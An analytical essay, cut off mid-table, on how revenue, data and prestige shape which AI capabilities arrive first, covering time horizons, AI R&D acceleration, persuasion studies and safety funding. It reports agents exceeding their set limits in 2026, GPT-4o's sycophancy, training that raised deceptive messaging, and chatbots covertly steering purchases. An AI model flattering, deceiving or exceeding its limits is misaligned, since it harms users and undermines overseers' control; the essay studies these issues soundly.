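Customers who pay for finished work should have little use for autonomy until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an agent costs $20 to run, and checking its work costs $100. If the agent fails, the customer has to hire the freelancer anyway. Trying the agent first costs $120 and saves $500 when it succeeds, so it saves money on average only if the agent succeeds more than 24% of the time. Revenue from whole projects should be close to zero below that point and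 rise quickly above it.

All these forces push developers towards long software tasks, so we can't tell from early autonomy in software which of them was responsible. Wages and revenue also push developers towards long work that is hard to check, such as running a marketing campaign, while data and prestige do not.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures autonomy with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR usually takes the average time of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

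In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier version of the measure, had already put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

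The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

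Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and concluded that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth since March 2025 began above the 2-to-30-minute range, so the similar difficulty of those tasks can't explain it.

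The larger doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work. In the simple model of fatal mistakes, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would finish 93% of three-hour tasks. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own data, that the company's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They did much better at checking on training runs (79%) than at complex programming for inference, the running of trained models, where they failed 75% of the time. Programs can test much of that code, so the failures are probably due to the difficulty of the work rather than a lack of graders.

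METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what the data account predicts.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring what customers pay for. It uses real freelance projects and measures how often an agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the invented prices above, the best agent of 2025 would have cost a customer money even if checking were free. Opus 5.5 and Astra would still fall slightly short of the threshold, and Fable 5.2 would save about $87 a project.

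A freelance project has a written brief and a final product, so it is easier to delegate than a job that depends on what colleagues know. Still, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that autonomy can grow even where a program can't grade the work. Either some of the skill carries over from software, or developers have found ways to train on work that is harder to check, perhaps with the rubrics they now buy from professionals.

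### When the work is AI research

AI research is a special case because the developer is its own customer. A shortage of researchers and competition both give it a motive to automate their work. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal, and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents now do three days' work for every day that OpenAI's human researchers do. But people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

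An agent that can run experiments is of limited use if it runs the wrong ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. The model describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model then designs another, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

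The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

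The quality of the final result doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's score, but their ability to exceed it has not improved as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance because they rarely repeated an experiment.

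The tasks are small and deliberately easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, but its direction matches what the data account predicts. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* (2026) that models still judge safety research proposals less well than experienced researchers do.

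### Acceleration at Anthropic

The main source of evidence that AI is already speeding up a developer's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data on models, compute and staffing for eleven weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

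The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

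METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. For example, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help.

We can't check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, and it took no payment from Anthropic. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the figure is a judgement even if we trust METR completely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone would fit a single jump in capability with no lasting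 change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

An earlier disclosure is another reason to treat company statements with care. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that the speed-up might plausibly be more than double, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. Doubled progress due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In a separate review, METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed this threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected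 from future models.

### How automated research feeds back

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall rate of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old rate, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, with output proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the speedup in labour is about 4 to 9 times, raised to perhaps 10 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report about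 12 times.

The ninefold requirement depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a tripling would need only 4.8 times the labour rather than nine times. AI can save compute as well as labour. If better choices made each hour of experiments worth 2.3 hours, as on TasteVal's small tasks, the ninefold requirement would fall to about fourfold, and developers could get further before a shortage of chips stopped them.

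Whether the acceleration builds on itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year, and each step makes researchers 25% faster. If every step requires the same amount of work, the second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64. If each step instead requires 30% more work than the one before, each takes 4% longer, and progress slows despite the help from AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

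In the economic model, automated research raises research productivity, η, by different amounts for different capabilities. Suppose that without automation, a capability that developers can test on a computer is four years away, and one that needs trials with real customers is three years away. If automation triples the pace of research that runs entirely on a computer and speeds up the rest by 20%, the first capability arrives in 16 months and the second in 30. The order reverses without any change in which one developers consider more valuable. An early decision to automate research can therefore affect the order of capabilities more than many later decisions about individual products.

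### Buyers who want reliability and control

Most customers need a success rate far higher than the 50% used to measure the horizon, since they would not employ a person who failed half the time. In the simple model of fatal mistakes, an agent with a 27-hour horizon can finish 80% of 8.7-hour tasks, 95% of two-hour tasks, and 99% of 23-minute tasks. A bank that insists on 99% could therefore use this agent only for tasks of about 23 minutes or less, despite its 27-hour horizon.

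Customers may still want to supervise a highly reliable agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of projects, but each unnoticed failure costs the customer $20,000. The expected loss is $200 a project, so a check that reliably catches failures is worth up to $200. A developer that lowers the price of checking from $150 to $50 saves the customer $100 a project, the same as if it had cut the agent's running cost by that amount. Customers' caution can therefore give developers a reason to improve oversight, as well as delaying unsupervised use.

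In several incidents during 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits that people had set for them, mostly in the developers' own research and testing. Customers' caution offers little protection there, because a developer can use an agent internally long before any outside buyer would accept it. The developers did respond to the incidents. OpenAI, for instance, paused some training and extended its monitoring, but only after its agents had shown that they could do damage. A cautious buyer would have asked for the monitoring before using the agents. Customers' caution therefore probably delays the release of autonomous agents more than their development.

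### Chosen, or easy?

OpenAI announced a target for automated research and reached it on schedule. This may be because it chose to prioritize that target, or because it announced something it already expected to happen. The areas where progress sped up are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and which are also easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If autonomy were only a side effect of general progress, we might expect progress on this test to have sped up too, though there is too little early data to be sure that it didn't.

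TasteVal is evidence for the other side. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet train models directly to choose experiments. If so, one of the most important parts of autonomous research has been improving rapidly as a by-product.

Autonomy probably came early both because software work is easy to check and because developers chose to pursue it. Ease of checking explains why it came first in software, since wages and revenue would also have favoured long legal and managerial work. Choice probably explains much of the speed, because developers bought the training environments, paid for the long attempts and set goals based on how much work an agent could do alone. A developer that wanted only a good assistant for programmers could have used the same tests to train on short tasks.

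An experiment like Moonshot's with hacking could separate the two explanations. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on tasks of every length and the other only on tasks that take a person less than an hour, and then compare their time horizons. If the second copy could still complete tasks that take a person a day, autonomy would be mostly a by-product, and choosing not to train for it would delay it only a little. Records of how much training compute developers used in each domain, which Anthropic has let METR see, would also help. If developers had used a lot of compute on long legal or managerial tasks and got poor results, that would show such work is hard to train for. If they had used very little, it would show that they had mostly chosen not to try.

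## How the forces act on persuasion

Developers had little obvious reason to work on persuasion. OpenAI set a public target for automated research, but a developer gets little credit for building persuasive AI. Yet by spring 2026, AI could change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than champion debaters, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Persuasion came early compared with freelance work, where the best AI agent had scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index a few months before.

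### Changing minds, selling and holding attention

The word "persuasion" covers several abilities that earn very different amounts of money. A chatbot can change what someone believes, for example about immigration, get them to choose one product over another, or hold their attention so that they keep talking or come back. These abilities don't necessarily go together. A chatbot that flatters people may hold their attention by agreeing with what they already believe, which is nearly the opposite of changing their minds.

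Selling has the clearest market, because almost every company has something to sell and can work out what a sale is worth. Attention is valuable to companies that show advertisements or want people to renew their subscriptions. Political campaigns and lobbyists will pay to change beliefs, but they are far fewer than companies with something to sell.

Making sales and holding attention also produce better training data than changing beliefs does. A company can automatically record purchases, clicks, thumbs-up ratings and extra minutes of conversation, and a popular chatbot collects huge numbers of these signals every day. A click is a nearly perfect score if the aim is to get clicks, though it doesn't show that the chatbot gave good advice. To score a change of belief, someone has to ask people what they think before and after the conversation, and again months later to see whether the change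 lasted.

Many business customers want accuracy instead. A bank that uses a chatbot to explain mortgages could be liable for false statements, so it will pay for accurate ones. A shop is in between, since it wants a chatbot that sells its products without getting the shop sued. OpenAI has been turning towards business customers. We therefore expect deliberate work on persuasion to start with selling products and holding attention, at companies that depend on advertising, and to turn to changing political beliefs last.

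### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, across 707 issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

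Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from size alone.

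Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models, and made a small version of Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on average for commercial models. Training the open-weight models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, despite widespread fears about tailored messages. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

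Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and developers can direct it more easily. Two equally capable models can therefore differ a lot in how persuasive they are, and a developer can increase or limit a model's persuasiveness without changing its size. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, a developer that enlarged a model to improve its programming would also make it more persuasive, even unintentionally. In the general-factor model, persuasiveness would then have a high loading on general capability.

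Developers can also make a model more persuasive by accident. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to change opinions about British politics when it retrained GPT-4o. The reward model is better evidence that a developer could make a model more persuasive on purpose, and the Llama result suggests that a much smaller organisation could too.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive, since a Llama model told to make things up produced more of them without becoming more persuasive. A model that packs 25 facts into one conversation may run out of good ones. For a developer whose customers pay for accuracy, the loss of accuracy is a reason not to train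 for persuasion in this way.

### Champion debaters and real petitions

The 2026 comparison with experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models by 4.6 points more.

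The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted most of the difference between groups.

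This experiment used general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed them to persuade by providing information. They apparently beat the champions because they knew a lot and wrote quickly, both qualities that any developer would want in an ordinary assistant. This is strong evidence that a model can become able to change minds through text without its developer aiming for it.

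Getting people to act may take a different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But how much a combination of model and instructions changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it won (the correlation was 0.05). In the second study, the instruction to use facts was the best of eight for changing opinions about the petition and the worst for getting signatures. The conversations mostly won signatures from people who already supported the cause. A campaign would therefore need one chatbot to turn out its supporters and a different one to convert its opponents.

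Most of the effect on opinions fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept about 40% of the change. Among 2,782 people contacted again five to ten months after the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

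All of this evidence comes from paid participants. In the comparison with debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would argue with a campaign's chatbot for that long without pay. A company with a popular assistant has less of this problem, because people already talk to the assistant every day. The experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation, so we don't know whether a hundred small pushes in the same direction would add up or fade just as quickly.

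### Training on whatever wins

Training a model to compete might also make it deceptive as a side effect. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by having two small open-weight models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in their more successful method, also on the audience's reasons. They told the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception.

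These are some of the results for the method that included the audience's reasons. A model that did not improve with training would win 50% of comparisons with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Comparisons won | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
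| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 products, and the measured deception rate for the untrained model alone varied from 1.8% to 2.5% between runs. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, since the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49 and hardly varied between runs. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so this training doesn't always lead to deception.

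The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, election disinformation no longer rose on average, although misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still did. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in selling carried over to humans, but these people only read the descriptions. In one pitch, a trained model said that a watch case was silicone, which the product information didn't mention. A customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a shop that depends on repeat customers gains from deception. It may be more accurate for elections, where voters can't quickly reverse their choice.

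El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's system blocked the election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. At least in this case, OpenAI restricted political persuasion but not the more profitable kinds.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

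OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation of the model's behaviour, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their business plan and regret it when the business fails, but by then the rating is already in the training data. The training favoured approval because approval is easier to measure than regret.

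Probably no one at OpenAI wanted a model that encouraged impulsive decisions. The quick withdrawal also shows that a developer can have good reasons to correct this kind of mistake. But the flattery was obvious, and a subtler form of influence might have stayed in the product much longer.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list of tracked risks

Ten days before the flattering update, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. The version of 15 April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had three.

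OpenAI's reasons appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms that meet a specific definition, and the company said persuasion did not fit it. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where AI-generated content comes from. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He accepts that the harms OpenAI has in mind are ordinary and reversible, but doubts they will stay that way as models improve.

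The later experiments give each side some support. An effect that falls to 1.9 points within months is hard to call a severe harm, at least from a single conversation. But AI was beating champion debaters within about a year of OpenAI's decision, so AI's persuasive ability was improving quickly when the company stopped tracking it.

Fortune (2025) reported another criticism, from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. He objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. This criticism may matter more, because further training can raise persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute does. A test of the original model could therefore miss much of the danger.

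Removing persuasion from the list takes away one reason for OpenAI to measure how persuasive its models are and to delay a model that is too persuasive, though it doesn't give OpenAI a reason to build the capability. The UK AI Security Institute, where Hackenburg and several of his co-authors work, now does some of that measurement, but it doesn't decide what OpenAI releases.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

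The financial incentives changed in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. InternetUA notes that the higher figure extrapolates from that single day, so $2 billion is the safer estimate.

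Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year would still be small for OpenAI. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Advertising would be 4% of this, or about $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were also saying that they saw little benefit from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

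OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence what the model says, as 杨 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. An experiment suggests how much revenue this policy might cost OpenAI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did.

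If publishers paid $1 for each sponsored choice, the chatbot's owner would earn about $27 per 100 readers with neutral descriptions and $61 with persuasion. Telling readers about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose one only from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, it still got 40.7% of readers to choose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15% noticed any bias. People probably think less carefully about a free e-book than about an expensive purchase, so the effect on ordinary shopping may be smaller.

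Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models from five developers. They did no special training and only changed the instructions, so the models already had the ability to sell. A company rule keeps it out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could change that rule very quickly and has a growing reason to do so. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had hoped for, and that a spokesman responded by pointing to the growth of advertising. But users might leave if they stopped trusting the answers, and Anthropic has already tried to attract them by mocking OpenAI's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign.

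### Goal, by-product or side effect

The ability to change minds seems to have arrived mostly as a by-product of knowledge and speed that developers wanted for other reasons. Flattery is better described as a side effect of training on approval, a reward that OpenAI had chosen for a different purpose. A developer can remove flattery by changing the reward, as OpenAI tried to do, but it can't easily reduce a model's knowledge or writing speed without making the model a worse assistant.

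Selling is the most likely of these abilities to become a deliberate goal, because customers pay for it and success can be scored automatically. The strongest evidence that it had become one would be a developer using purchases or advertising income as a reward in training. Even if every advertisement stayed in a separate, labelled box and advertisers had no say in the model's answers, training that rewarded the answers people read just before clicking on an ad could teach the model to write answers that made people want to buy something.

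## How the forces act on safety-relevant capabilities

Some safety-relevant capabilities have ordinary customers. For example, a shop that would pay for a persuasive chatbot will also pay for one that quotes the right price. Other capabilities mostly protect people who never buy anything from the developer, and according to the theory of directed technical change, those benefits attract no research. If the theory is right, knowing who pays for each capability should help predict the order in which developers build them.

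### Who pays

Customers pay for reliability and instruction following, since an agent that does something other than what they asked is no use to them even if it is harmless. The availability of training data also favors instruction following, because a program can check whether an answer has fewer than 200 words or whether an agent left certain files alone.

Defensive security also has buyers. A bank will pay to find flaws in its own software before a thief does, and a state will pay to protect its power grid. But much important software is free, and the thousands of companies that rely on it can each wait for another to pay for repairs. We therefore expect defensive security to come somewhat later than reliability, and to reach rich organisations first.

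Few customers pay directly for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), alignment research, or scalable oversight (supervising an AI system that is better at the task than its supervisors). A developer gains if this work prevents an accident, but most of the people it protects pay nothing. Success is also hard to check and usually brings little fame. All the forces therefore suggest that developers will leave this work until last.

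### What came first

Safety-relevant capabilities have so far arrived in roughly the order these forces would suggest. Training on people's judgements came first and made models follow instructions well enough to become the first AI assistants. Defensive security came next. In the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of policy proposals, the American think tank IFP describes how Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it in time for it to be fixed. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for the same kind of work.

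OpenAI now uses some interpretability, in detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. But it extended its monitoring only after its agents had acted outside the limits set for them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

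This order doesn't show that customers' willingness to pay was the cause, because ease of checking predicts the same order. Legal advice is a more useful case because law firms would pay a lot for an AI that never misstated the law, but checking its advice takes an expert. If reliability improves much more slowly in law than in coding, the supply of easily checked data matters more than customers' willingness to pay.

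Defence against biological attack may also lag behind defence against hackers for reasons that have little to do with AI developers. IFP points out that defenders can put better software tools to use quickly, whereas a deadly virus could spread faster than anyone could deploy a vaccine. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in a day, manufacturing it and testing it on people would still take time.

### Safety's share of papers, money and compute

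People who argue that safety is neglected often cite two figures that are now out of date and measure different fields: safety's share of AI papers, put at about 2%, and its annual funding, put at about $100 million. IFP quotes both together.

The 2% figure comes from the first analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024). ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2%. ETO defined safety very broadly, so research on catastrophic risks alone would have been a smaller share.

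In a newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading AI conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The share about safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, though the 2026 figure doesn't include one of the three conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at five companies and six universities and also counted reliability research, which gives a higher share.

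| Source | Papers covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research worldwide, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers from 11 leading institutions | 12.5% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two leading conferences in 2026 | 8.3% |

The rise within the conference series is better evidence of growth than the difference between 2% and 8.3%, because ETO covered far more journals and used a wider definition. The conference figures also leave out blog posts, reports and unpublished company work, which include a lot of safety research.

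Interpretability is the largest subject among the conference papers, with 657 of 2,328. A theory based on who pays does not easily explain this. Academic researchers can study open-weight models fairly cheaply, and they get credit for publishing whether or not anyone buys the result. Scalable oversight has 164 papers and monitoring has 53. AI control, which designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them, has only nine.

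In ETO's data, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety research can evidently bring prestige, at least under ETO's broad definition, although the comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the papers or where their authors work.

The $100 million figure probably comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which lists grants totaling $111.2 million for 2024. More than half of that money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. The total excludes spending on safety teams inside companies, which the overview estimates at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million).

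Funding has since grown a lot. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from summer 2026, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the list counts some money twice. It also includes funding for work other than technical safety research. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The 2026 total is about sixteen times the earlier $111.2 million, but funding for technical research has probably grown less than that.

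Even $1.8 billion is a small sum by the standards of AI companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, the company would spend $1.8 billion in less than 17 days.

The best figure for safety's share of compute also comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of the year. If 6% was typical of that period, safety work used roughly $580 million of it. That is more than all the listed funders gave in all of 2025, so estimates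 based on grants miss one of the largest sources of money for safety.

A single week may not be typical, and a company has some freedom to decide what counts as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. Still, 6% is far below the 20% that OpenAI once promised to its Superalignment team.

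Safety staff are harder to count, because someone who makes a coding agent more reliable may be working on both safety and a product. Authorship gives a rough idea of their output. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so these three developers helped to write at most a tenth of the total. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside these developers and dedicated safety organisations. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the study could retrieve had a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

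### The safety tax

The "safety tax" is the extra money, compute or time a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to build a system with safeguards rather than without them. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a measurable example. If every monitored experiment uses 20% more compute, a fixed compute budget covers only about 83% as many experiments. The tax varies between developers, since Anthropic saw no need to pause its training when OpenAI did.

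Automated research could raise or lower this tax. Suppose that building a system takes $100 million of capabilities research, and making it safe takes another $20 million. Now suppose AI makes one or both kinds of research ten times cheaper, but the amount of work required stays the same.

| What AI makes cheaper | Capabilities research | Safety research | Safety tax |
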